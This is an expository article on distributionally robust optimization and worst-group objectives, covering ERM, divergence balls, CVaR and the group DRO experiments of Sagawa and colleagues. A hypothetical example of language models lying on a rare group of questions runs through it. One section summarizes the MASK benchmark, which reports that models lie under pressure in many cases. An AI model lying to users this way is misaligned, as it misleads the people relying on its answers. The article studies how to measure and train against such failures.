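# Worst-group objectives and distributionally robust optimization for rare subpopulations

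## Average loss, worst-group loss and robust optimization before 2019

Training adjusts a machine learning model's parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how bad the model's output is on a given example. The standard objective is the average loss over all training examples, and minimizing it is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). A worst-group objective is the average loss over only the part of the data that the model currently handles worst. Such objectives belong to a wider family, distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which developed in operations research for problems like stocking a shop when demand is unknown. Machine learning researchers took it up, mostly in the 2010s, because models with high overall accuracy kept failing on particular accents, dialects and faces. A language model that is honest on nearly all questions but dishonest on one rare kind would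 have a similar fault.

### Why the average neglects a rare group

A group is a defined subset of inputs, such as speech in one accent or questions of one kind. If group g makes up a share p_g of the data and has mean loss L_g, the average loss is the sum of p_g × L_g over all groups. Each group therefore influences training in proportion to its share, and a rare group has very little influence.

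Take two language models and a set of questions of which 0.5% belong to a rare group. Count a dishonest answer (for now, simply a statement the model does not believe) as loss 1 and an honest answer as loss 0. Model A is dishonest on 1% of the common questions and on 60% of the rare group. Its average is 0.995 × 1% + 0.005 × 60%, or about 1.3%. Model B is dishonest on 2% of questions in both groups, so its average is 2%. By average loss, A is the better model. By worst-group loss, which is the loss on whichever group does worst, B is better by a wide margin, 2% against 60%. Put as honesty rates, A has an average honesty of 98.7% and a worst-group honesty of 40%, while B scores 98% on both. (Worst-group accuracy is the same idea for classifiers: the accuracy on the group where it is lowest.)

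Cutting dishonesty on the common questions by a tenth of a percentage point lowers the average as much as cutting it by 19.9 points in the rare group. If the model can't do well on both, training on the average can therefore make the rare group much worse for a small gain on the common questions. *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler, 2016) points out that a model with zero loss on every example minimizes both the average and the maximum, so the two objectives favor different solutions only when the model doesn't reach zero loss on every example.

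Two simple remedies keep the average but change each group's share of it. Reweighting multiplies the loss of rare-group examples by a fixed factor, usually the inverse of the group's frequency. Subsampling discards examples from the large groups until all groups are the same size. With equal shares, A's average becomes 30.5% and B's stays at 2%, so either remedy would favor B here. But the factor stays fixed throughout training, and a rare group is not necessarily a difficult one. If the large group does worst, inverse-frequency weights reduce its influence.

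### The min-max problem

DRO lets the weights depend on the model. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) motivates DRO by the shortcomings of two related approaches. Stochastic programming minimizes expected loss under a probability distribution that is assumed to be known but seldom is. Robust optimization, which Soyster proposed in 1973, uses no probabilities and guards against the worst parameter value in some set, which can make its decisions far too cautious. DRO is a middle ground between the two, and it predates robust optimization. In 1958, Herbert Scarf studied a newsvendor who must choose how much stock to buy knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Many distributions share that mean and variance, so the newsvendor cannot compute an expected profit, but can choose the stock that gives the highest expected profit under the least favorable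 of them.

In general form the problem is

min over θ of [ max over Q in 𝒰 of E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)] ]

where θ stands for the model's parameters, z for an example, ℓ for the loss, and E_Q for the mean when examples come from the distribution Q. The set 𝒰 is the uncertainty set (Kuhn and many others in operations research say "ambiguity set"), and it holds every distribution against which the model should be safe. The formula reads from the inside out. For a given model, an imagined adversary picks the distribution in 𝒰 on which that model does worst. Training then searches for the model whose worst distribution does it the least harm. If 𝒰 contains only the training distribution, the adversary has no choice to make and the problem is ERM again.

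Everything therefore hangs on what goes into 𝒰. Group DRO, in the formulation of Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, fills it with all mixtures of the defined groups: every distribution that leaves each group as it is inside and changes only the shares. The adversary picks shares q_g that are nonnegative and add up to one, and the loss it inflicts is the sum of q_g × L_g. That sum is a weighted mean of the group losses. A weighted mean cannot exceed the largest of the numbers in it, and it equals the largest when all the weight sits there. So the maximum over infinitely many mixtures is just the maximum over a handful of groups:

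max over q of Σ q_g L_g = max over g of L_g

For model A, a mixture with a share q of rare questions gives a dishonesty rate of 1% + 59% × q, which rises steadily to 60% at q = 1. Finding the worst mixture is a linear program, whose optimum always lies at a corner of the feasible region, here q = 1. Minimizing worst-group loss is therefore equivalent to being robust to any change in the group shares. Group DRO needs a group label on every training example, but not on the inputs the model meets later.

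The argument holds for groups of any size, including groups of a single example. With one example per group, the objective becomes the highest loss on any one input, which Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler study. They argue for this objective when data divide into typical and rare scenarios, and show conditions under which a few rare examples are enough to learn the rare scenario, provided the model gets them right. They also concede that a single outlier can make the minimizer meaningless. Worst-group loss is a milder standard because it is still an average over the examples in a group. Model B, which lies 2% of the time in every group, could still lie every time on some questions, as long as they make up no more than 2% of their group.

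### Balls of distributions around the data

Before researchers used named groups, the usual uncertainty set was a ball containing all distributions within some f-divergence of the training data (operations researchers write φ for f). Let w(z) be the ratio of how often Q produces example z to how often the training distribution P does. The divergence of Q from P is the mean of f(w(z)) under P, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(w) = (w − 1)² gives a common version of the χ²-divergence, and f(w) = w log w gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In effect, the adversary assigns each training example a weight. The weights must average one, and the radius of the ball limits how far they may stray from one. The adversary can't put weight on kinds of input that never occur in the data. Balls based on the Wasserstein distance allow that, but they make the computation harder.

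These balls began as a way of handling sampling error. Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2011), in *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities*, a working paper that the journal *Management Science* published in 2013, start from a decision maker who has estimated the probabilities of m scenarios from N observations. The true probabilities lie somewhere near the observed frequencies, and classical statistics gives a region that contains them with, say, 95% confidence. For smooth divergences that region is approximately a ball with radius

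ρ = f″(1) / (2N) × (the 95% point of a χ² distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom)

With ten scenarios, 1,000 observations and the χ²-divergence above, this comes to about 0.017. The ball shrinks as data accumulate, and in the limit the robust decision is the same as the ordinary one. Ben-Tal and colleagues also show that for most of the standard divergences the resulting linear problems can be solved in polynomial time, which largely explains why the approach spread.

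The concern for a rare subpopulation is that a model may do badly on it even if the training frequencies are exactly right, a problem that no amount of data removes. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, therefore keep the radius fixed as the data grow. They work with a dual form of the problem, which turns the adversary's search into an ordinary minimization over one or two extra numbers. For the family of divergences they concentrate on, the dual form shows that the robust loss depends only on losses above some threshold η, so being robust to a change of distribution is equivalent to doing well on the hardest examples.

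In one of Duchi and Namkoong's simulated regressions, the effect of one variable changes in only 5% of cases. Larger balls lowered the 90th percentile of the loss and slightly raised the average, as intended. Robustness can also require more data. If f grows only as w to the power 1.5, which allows the adversary quite extreme weights, the excess worst-case loss shrinks with the cube root of the sample size instead of the square root, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving it then takes about eight times the data instead of four times. Duchi and Namkoong leave open how to choose f and the radius. One of their two rules of thumb is to sort the data by label value into five parts and keep the setting that does best on the worst held-out part, which is a worst-group criterion.

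### Conditional value-at-risk

The easiest of these objectives to picture is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the mean loss over the worst fixed fraction α of examples. It comes from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, proposed it as a quantity to minimize when choosing a portfolio. The formula is

CVaR_α(θ) = min over η of { η + (1/α) × E[max(ℓ(θ; z) − η, 0)] }

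Suppose 1% of examples have loss 2 and the rest have loss 0.1. The mean is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.119, which looks unremarkable. CVaR at α = 5% is the mean loss over the worst 5% of the data, which consists of the 1% with loss 2 and another 4% with loss 0.1, so it equals (0.01 × 2 + 0.04 × 0.1) / 0.05 = 0.48. The formula gives the same value at η = 0.1, where only the 1% with loss 2 exceed the threshold, by 1.9 each, and the result is 0.1 + 20 × 0.01 × 1.9 = 0.48. CVaR equals the average loss at α = 100% and 2 at α = 1%.

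CVaR is also a DRO objective. Duchi and Namkoong show that its uncertainty set contains every subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the data, so a model with low CVaR at 5% has low loss on every group of that size or larger, including groups nobody has identified. This guarantee is strong, but the drawback is that CVaR measures loss on whichever examples have the highest losses, whether or not they have anything in common.

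Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, explain why this leads to overcautious models. An example can have a high loss because its input is of a hard kind, or because its outcome was, by chance, far from what anyone could have predicted. A ball over inputs and outcomes together lets the adversary select examples of the second kind, which no model could get right and which in practice include mislabeled examples. A wider ball allows more implausible selections, and the model performs worse on ordinary inputs in order to guard against them. In their toy regression, ERM badly underestimated the loss on the worst subpopulation, while the objective based on the ball overestimated it. They propose letting the adversary choose only among inputs, after averaging out the randomness in the outcome. This requires either several recorded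 outcomes for each input or an assumption that similar inputs have similar expected losses.

### Minority users who leave

The best argument for using a ball anyway is that one often doesn't know the groups. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) consider a service, such as speech recognition, whose operator retrains it on data from current users and does not record each user's group. Users for whom it works badly tend to leave. Their group then makes up less of the next round's training data, so the next model serves it worse and more of them leave.

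Even a very small model can produce the effect. Suppose half the users are at −1 and half at 1, the model is a single number, and each user's loss is the squared distance to it. Average loss is lowest at 0, where both groups have the same loss. But if a few more users happen to leave the group at 1, the best number moves toward −1, which raises the loss for the group at 1 and drives out more of its users. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that with a retention rate of exp(−loss), the solution at 0 is unstable and the only other fixed points are the two group means. In a simulated classification task with two groups of equal initial size, chance fluctuations alone started this process, and in most runs the disadvantaged group was rapidly losing accuracy after 300 rounds of retraining. Under DRO with a χ² ball, that group's accuracy held at about 80%.

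They also tested DRO with crowd workers. They trained simple autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets, with varying shares of African-American and Standard-American English, and had the workers use a system to retype held-out tweets in one dialect or the other. Across 1,000 such sessions, DRO raised median satisfaction in the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to keep using the system from 0.70 to 0.85, with only a slight loss for the majority dialect. The workers were not necessarily speakers of the dialect they typed, and the long-run dynamics come from a simulation fitted to their answers, not from a live service. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that DRO helps the smaller dialect at a given moment than it is for the spiral.

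The guarantee requires a large χ² ball. To cover an unknown group with share α, Hashimoto and colleagues use a radius of (1/α − 1)², which is 81 for a group of 10% and 39,601 for one of 0.5%. This is larger than necessary. A distribution that keeps only the group gives its members weight 1/α and everyone else weight zero, so its divergence is 1/α − 1, or 199 for the 0.5% group. Both radii are far larger than the 0.017 needed to account for sampling error. Even the smaller ball contains every other selection of 0.5% of the examples, including the 0.5% with the highest losses for whatever reason. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that a cluster of outliers, or of examples planted by an attacker, can look just like a minority group. They advise against using the method for high-stakes decisions such as loans, where the minority it protects may not be the one with a history of mistreatment.

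### When the robust classifier is the ordinary one

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (conference version 2018) that DRO over a divergence ball can yield the same classifier as minimizing average loss.

Their first theorem concerns the error rate, where each example has loss 0 or 1. The adversary shifts weight onto the errors, and since all errors are equally bad, it gains nothing by favoring some over others. The loss it can inflict therefore depends only on how many errors there are. Of two classifiers, the one with the lower average error also has the lower robust error, except that the two tie once the adversary can push both to 100%. For example, within a χ² ball of radius 0.5, the adversary can raise model A's dishonesty rate from 1.3% to 9.3% and model B's from 2% to 11.9%. A still has the lower rate,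 and the calculation ignores the concentration of A's failures in one kind of question, which was the whole objection to A.

Because the error rate has no useful gradient, training uses a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy. Hu and colleagues have two further theorems for that case. The first shows that if the model can represent any function and the true distribution is known, then for the common losses DRO has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. The second drops these strong assumptions. It shows that for any differentiable model with a single real-valued output, even with finite data, every stationary point of DRO training is also a stationary point of ordinary average-loss training with a "steeper" loss, one that reacts more sharply to examples the model already handles badly. In classification, a steeper loss mostly increases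 sensitivity to outliers. In regression, DRO can provide real robustness because the training loss is also the one that matters afterwards.

This doesn't refute Hashimoto and colleagues. Their simulated classifier was linear and the best line differed between the two groups, so a steeper loss can move the line they share. Their autocomplete system predicted word probabilities and was not a classifier judged by its error rate. Hu and colleagues establish only that optimizing over a ball doesn't guarantee a different classifier, and that one should expect less from it as the model becomes more flexible.

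They trace the problem to the adversary's freedom to weight every example separately. In their remedy, the user sorts the data into categories by class, subclass, or time and place of collection, and the adversary must give all examples in a category the same weight, which moves the method from balls to structured groups. With the same divergence and radius of 0.5, the adversary can now raise the rare group's share from 0.5% to about 5.5%, which brings A to 4.2%, but it cannot change B.

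| What the objective measures | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all questions | 1.3% | 2.0% | A |
| χ² ball of radius 0.5, a weight for each answer | 9.3% | 11.9% | A |
| The same ball, a weight for each group | 4.2% | 2.0% | B |
| Any mixture of groups (worst group) | 60% | 2.0% | B |

Their experiments with linear classifiers mostly support this. On the benchmark dataset Adult, with the classes as categories, the error under the worst permitted shift in class shares was 30.4% for both average loss and the unstructured ball, and 19.1% for the structured version. The structured version's ordinary error was higher, at 18.7% against 15.3% for average loss. On satimage, another benchmark, the structured version did not improve the shifted error (39.6% against 39.5%) and raised the ordinary error by seven points. Hu and colleagues note that some advantage was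 to be expected, because the structured method minimizes the quantity being measured.

Group DRO, the last row of the table, uses the structured set with no limit on the divergence. The theorems don't apply to it because the adversary can no longer put extra weight on individual errors. However, someone has to define the groups in advance, and group DRO doesn't protect against a weakness that cuts across all of them.

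### What counts as a dishonest answer

Somebody also has to choose the loss. For honesty the choice is less obvious than it looks, because researchers use the word both for giving correct answers and for saying what the model believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, call the first accuracy and keep "honesty" for the second, and they complain that developers often report accuracy as honesty. On their definitions, a model is inaccurate when its belief is false, and it lies when it makes a statement that differs from its belief and intends the listener to accept it. A model can therefore be inaccurate but honest, if it sincerely repeats a common misconception, or accurate but dishonest, if it knows the right figure and gives a flattering one.

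Measuring the second sense takes more work because it requires identifying the model's belief as well as its statement. Ren and colleagues take a model's belief to be the answer it consistently gives to neutral questions. For each of 1,500 facts, they first put the model under pressure, for instance by having it draft a press statement that would read better with a false claim in it. They then ask about the same fact neutrally three times, adding two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. They count a lie if the statement under pressure contradicts the belief. They don't count evasions, answers without a stable belief behind them, or omissions of an inconvenient truth.

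Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Lying rates for ten well-known models of the time ranged from 27% to 63%. These rates are high because every question in the benchmark applies pressure, so they describe one deliberately difficult group and are weak evidence of a model's average honesty in ordinary use.

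A worst-group objective would target different questions under the two senses of honesty. If the loss measures correctness, the worst group will probably be the hardest questions, and the model may need knowledge it lacks to improve on them. If the loss measures lying, the worst group will be the questions on which something leads the model to say other than what it believes. The rates for models A and B measure lying, and "honesty" without further qualification means not lying.

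A rare group is a kind of input that seldom comes up, whereas a rare output is one the model seldom produces even on a fixed kind of input. Language models usually draw their answers at random, so the same question may get 9,999 honest answers and one lie. If a model lies once in 10,000 answers on every kind of question, its worst-group rate equals its average, and a worst-group objective has no worse group to give more weight to. Model A instead fails on a rare group. It would answer about twelve of twenty questions from that group dishonestly, but a tester would have to know which questions to ask.

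## 2019: group DRO on neural networks and its dependence on regularization

Hu and colleagues tested their structured groups on linear classifiers, which, unlike large neural networks, usually can't fit every training example. Researchers call networks that can do so overparameterized, and often train them until no training errors remain. A model with zero training loss minimizes both the ERM and worst-group objectives, so the objectives no longer distinguish between such models. Sagawa and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied group DRO to standard networks for images and text. It mostly failed until they added strong regularization, meaning anything that stops a model from fitting its training data perfectly. Worst-group accuracy was then 11 to 41 percentage points higher than that of the best ERM models they trained.

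### Three datasets with a misleading shortcut

Each dataset contains a spurious feature, which predicts the label in most of the data, and a core feature, which predicts it in every group. Each combination of label and spurious feature value is a group.

Sagawa et al. built the first dataset, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of forests, lakes or the ocean. They labeled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all others as landbirds. The bird is the core feature, and the background is the spurious one. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background. There are about 3,500 landbirds on land, about 1,060 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land.

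CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the spurious feature is gender. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) report in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that 24% of the women in the training set are blond, compared with 2% of the men.

In MultiNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers wrote many of the contradictions by adding a negation, so "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing" in the second sentence suggests a contradiction. About 76% of pairs with one of these words are contradictions, compared with 30% of the rest. The shortcut applies to fewer examples than in the other datasets, since only about 7% of pairs contain one of the words.

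| Dataset | Training examples | Groups | Smallest group | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 4 | 56 waterbirds on land | 1.2% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 4 | 1,387 blond men | 0.9% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 6 | 1,521 entailments with a negation | 0.7% |

Researchers still use these benchmarks. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) uses all three, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) uses the two image datasets.

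Worst-group accuracy is easier to measure on Waterbirds than it would be on most real data. Sagawa and colleagues made the images themselves, so they could place half of each kind of bird on each background in the validation and test sets, which gave them enough examples of the rare groups. They compute average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training set, so that it still describes the skewed data. They note that tuning for the worst group would be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set.

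### Networks that fit everything

The experiments used ResNet50, a standard image classifier, for the photographs and BERT, a language model from 2018, for the sentence pairs. Both were pretrained on other data. With default settings and training to convergence, ERM reached average test accuracies of 97.3% on Waterbirds, 94.8% on CelebA and 82.5% on MultiNLI. Its worst-group accuracies were 60.0% on Waterbirds, 65.7% on MultiNLI and 41.1% on CelebA, where random guessing would get about 50%.

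A slide presentation by Sagawa and colleagues breaks down the Waterbirds errors by group. The ERM network misclassified 0.4% of landbirds on land and 5% of waterbirds on water, but 21% of landbirds on water and 40% of waterbirds on land, so it evidently relied on the background. Waterbirds on land are so rare that their 40% error rate adds less than half a percentage point to the average error.

Group DRO should have corrected this, but on CelebA it again scored 41.1%, and on MultiNLI it scored 66.4%, less than a point better than ERM. The ERM networks already classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group correctly. When every group's training loss is close to zero, so is the highest of them, and the adversary gains nothing by moving weight from one group to another. The failure was in generalization, the step from training examples to new ones, and group DRO acts only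 on the training loss. A network can get 56 waterbirds on land right by memorization, fitting each picture through its own noise, so that nothing carries over to the next waterbird on land. (Follow-up work from 2020 examines how this depends on the size of the network.)

Waterbirds was a partial exception. Group DRO reached 76.9% against 60.0% for ERM, although both networks classified every training image correctly. Sagawa and colleagues summarize the default setting as showing no improvement, which is too strong for this dataset. The choice of test images adds an uncertainty of about two points to each figure, too little to explain the gap. One possible explanation is that many networks fit the training data perfectly, with zero loss, and are therefore equally good by both objectives. The two procedures may end at different networks because they weight the groups differently during training.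 The experiment doesn't test this, and variation between training runs could also have contributed.

Fixed weights have the same weakness. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs while weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the class weights clearly shifted the predictions. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), the weights had no clear relation to the share of images that a network classified as dogs. Networks trained with different class weights agreed with each other 82% of the time, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%).

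For linear classifiers, theory explains why the weights lose their effect. If a straight boundary can separate the two classes, training keeps enlarging the parameters, since that always lowers the loss a little further, and the boundary drifts toward the one with the widest margin on both sides. That boundary depends on where the nearest points lie, not on how much each point counts. Byrd and Lipton found that penalizing large parameters restored some of the weights' effect. Dropout, another common form of regularization, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. They find the penalty unsatisfactory as a remedy because it makes a weight's effect depend on the penalty's strength, which seems unrelated, and nobody knows how to set one to suit the other.

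### What stronger regularization changes

Sagawa and colleagues tried two ways of preventing a perfect fit. The first was an ℓ2 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. They raised λ from the ResNet50 default of 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The second was early stopping. They trained the image networks for one epoch instead of 300 (Waterbirds) or 50 (CelebA), and BERT for three instead of 20. The table gives test accuracies.

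| Setting | Dataset | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Waterbirds | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Default | CelebA | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Default | MultiNLI | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
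| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

When a network can't fit all its training data, the objective determines which examples it gets wrong. With the strong penalty on CelebA, ERM classified 95.7% of all training images correctly but only 40.4% of those in its worst group. Group DRO raised worst-group training accuracy to 93.4%, and most of that accuracy carried over to the test set, where the worst group reached 86.7%.

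Group DRO had moderately lower average accuracy than ERM in most of these comparisons. With early stopping, it was between 0.6 and 2.8 points below ERM. With the strong penalty, it was 2.3 points below on CelebA and 0.9 above on Waterbirds. ERM's average on Waterbirds was higher with its default settings, about four points above that of the early-stopped group DRO network.

Without group DRO, regularization lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3% with the penalty and to 6.7% with early stopping, because errors on the smallest group, 1.2% of the data, raise the average loss least. The largest gaps in the table, such as 6.7% for ERM against 86.0% for group DRO, are therefore partly due to a setting that is unusually bad for ERM. A fair comparison tunes regularization separately for each method.

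On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues tried seven strengths of the penalty, from 0.01 to 10. None improved BERT's worst-group accuracy, and some lowered it. Only early stopping worked. BERT also uses dropout by default, but the group DRO version still fitted 99% of its worst training group. So a developer can't count on the form of regularization that worked for a different network.

Idrissi and colleagues later confirmed this dependence with a much wider search. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on these three datasets and a fourth, of toxic online comments, then restricted the choice to networks with a weak penalty and no early stopping. Under this restriction, group DRO lost 10.3 points of worst-group accuracy on average and reweighting lost 12. ERM lost 9.4, so good worst-group accuracy depends on regularization whatever the objective. Subsampling lost only 1.5,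 presumably because it removes the imbalance from the data instead of correcting for it in the loss. The regularization strength also has to be chosen well. Group DRO lost 14.9 points when Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group validation accuracy.

### The algorithm

Solving the min-max problem exactly would mean recomputing every group's loss over the whole dataset after each change to the model. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a running weight q_g for each group and adjust weights and model together. The weights add up to one. Each step goes as follows:

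1. Pick a group g at random, all groups being equally likely, and draw one training example from it.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q × loss), where the loss is the model's loss on that example and η_q is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
4. Change the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to q_g.

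The calculation is easiest to follow in a full-batch version, which updates all groups at once from their mean losses. Take two groups with weights of 0.5 each, losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and a step size of 0.5:

first group: 0.5 × exp(0.5 × 0.2) = 0.553

second group: 0.5 × exp(0.5 × 1.0) = 0.824

Dividing by the sum, 1.377, gives new weights of about 0.40 and 0.60. The model then takes a step to lower 0.40 times the first group's loss plus 0.60 times the second's. If the losses never changed, each update would multiply the ratio of the second group's weight to the first's by exp(0.4), about 1.5, and after ten updates the second group would have 98% of the weight. Normally the second group's loss falls as its weight grows, and the weights stop changing when the two losses are equal.

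The actual algorithm sees one group at a time, so any draw raises the weight of the group drawn. From equal weights, a draw from the first group would raise its weight to 0.52, and a draw from the second would raise that group's to 0.62. Over many draws, the group with the higher loss wins. (In their experiments, Sagawa and colleagues process small batches of examples, and they add momentum to the parameter updates.)

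An earlier algorithm for group DRO picked the single worst group at each iteration, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Adjusting the group weights gradually avoids this instability, and each epoch takes less than 5% longer than in ordinary training.

They also prove a bound on the error after T steps. Let ε_T be the gap between the worst-group loss of the averaged model, whose parameters are the mean over all T steps, and the lowest worst-group loss that any allowed model can reach. With m groups,

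E[ε_T] ≤ 2m × √( 10 × (B_Θ² × B_∇² + B_ℓ² × log m) / T )

where B_Θ limits the size of the parameter vector, B_∇ the size of the gradient and B_ℓ the loss on any example. The error falls with the square root of T, so halving it takes four times as many steps. With all three limits set to 1 and four groups, the formula guarantees an error of 0.1 after about 153,000 steps. With 64 groups it takes about 85 million.

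*Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) attributes the steep dependence on m to the uniform choice of groups in step 1 of the algorithm, which makes the gradient estimates noisy. The paper's own algorithms reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of m, to near the theoretical minimum.

All of these bounds assume that the loss is convex in the parameters, which means roughly that it is shaped like a single bowl. This is true for logistic regression but not for ResNet50 or BERT, so the evidence that the algorithm works for neural networks is experimental. Guarantees without convexity are weaker. For instance, *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) proves that its DRO method for deep networks reaches a point where the gradient is nearly zero, but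 the model at that point need not be good. A better bound would not have prevented the failures with default settings, because the algorithm had already brought the worst group's training accuracy to 99% or more in those cases.

### An allowance for small groups

Even with strong regularization, small groups generalized worse than large ones. In the Waterbirds network with the strong penalty, accuracy dropped by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Equal training losses therefore lead to unequal test losses. Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding an estimate of each group's gap to its training loss:

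min over θ of [ max over g of { L_g + C / √n_g } ]

Here L_g is the training loss of group g, n_g is the number of training examples in it, and C is a constant to tune. The square root comes from standard generalization bounds, in which the gap between training and test loss shrinks roughly as 1/√n_g. With C = 2, the value that did best on the Waterbirds validation set, the allowance is 2/√56 = 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, the largest group. The two adjusted losses are therefore equal when the training loss on the 56 waterbirds on land is about 0.23 lower than the training loss on landbirds on land.

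Adding this allowance raised worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gaps differ less between groups, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. Setting C too high shifts the errors to the large groups, as happened on Waterbirds with C = 4. In ERM, the allowance would not change the ranking of models, because it would add the same constant to every model's average loss.

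### Fixed weights or adaptive weights

Reweighting is simpler than group DRO, and for convex losses, some set of fixed group weights leads to the same model. Suppose the model is a single number θ and two groups have losses θ² and 4(θ − 1)². The worst-group loss is lowest at θ = 2/3, where both losses are 0.44. Minimizing a weighted average of the losses, with weights 2/3 and 1/3, gives the same θ. Inverse-frequency reweighting, which gives the groups equal weight, leads to θ = 0.8 and a worst-group loss of 0.64. The right weights depend on the shapes of the losses, not on group size, and finding them generally requires solving the DRO problem first.

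Without convexity, there may be no such weights. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with one parameter and two data points, each of which is its own group. The higher of the two losses is 0.6 at the DRO solution, but every choice of fixed weights leads to one of two other solutions, where the higher loss is 1.0. This can happen if, for example, both losses are 0.6 at the DRO solution, while each alternative has a loss of 0 on one point and 1 on the other. The weighted average at the DRO solution is then 0.6 for any weights, but the alternative with zero loss on the more heavily weighted point has a weighted average of at most 0.5, so minimizing the weighted average never selects the DRO solution.

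This may rarely matter in practice. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, prove that under weak conditions a DRO solution is always a stationary point (a point where the gradient is zero) of the loss on some fixed mixture of the groups. In cases like the counterexample, that point is a peak or a ridge rather than a valley. They doubt that large networks end up at such points, because the loss surface around the path of training is nearly flat apart from a few directions that curve upward. They also show that the usual algorithms, which alternate between adjusting the weights and the model, can't find such a solution even where one exists. On their account, group DRO is in practice a way of finding good weights, and well-chosen fixed weights would do about as well.

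The experiments show that the usual fixed weights are not always well chosen. Sagawa and colleagues tuned the penalty and stopping time separately for each method, using validation accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues later repeated the comparison with a wider search that also varied the learning rate and batch size. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Experiment | Dataset | ERM | Reweighting | Group DRO |
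|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | Waterbirds | 85.5% | 87.6% | 87.1% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | CelebA | 79.7% | 84.3% | 86.9% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | MultiNLI | 67.6% | 69.6% | 78.0% |

Only the MultiNLI result is equally clear in both experiments. Inverse-frequency weights make each entailment with a negation count 44 times as much as an entailment without one. In the 2019 experiment, this overemphasized the rare group at the expense of the others, and the model did slightly worse on its worst group than under ERM. Group DRO can reduce a group's weight once the model performs well on it. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that balancing doesn't help when a shortcut appears in only a small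 part of the data, because it reduces the effective amount of training data enough to cancel the benefit.

On the image datasets, the wider search removed most of group DRO's advantage. Well-tuned ERM came within two points of it on Waterbirds and about seven on CelebA, and the differences between group DRO, reweighting and subsampling were not statistically significant. Subsampling had the highest figure on Waterbirds, 89.1%, although it uses only 56 images per group, or 224 of the 4,795. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that either these tasks are too easy or the weighting methods make poor use of the data that subsampling discards. The large gains over ERM in the 2019 paper came partly from its narrow tuning of ERM. The main evidence for group DRO over simpler remedies comes from MultiNLI.

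### Groups that are imprecise, too hard or too small

All these results use groups built around a shortcut the researchers already knew about. Sagawa and colleagues also tested less exact groups on CelebA. They replaced gender with a related feature, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones, such as eyeglasses and smiling. With the hair label, that makes 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for group DRO with the exact groups and 37.8% for ERM, all with the strong penalty. Rough groups can thus be good enough if one feature is closely related to the real shortcut. The test doesn't cover a shortcut that nobody suspected. Later work studies training without group labels.

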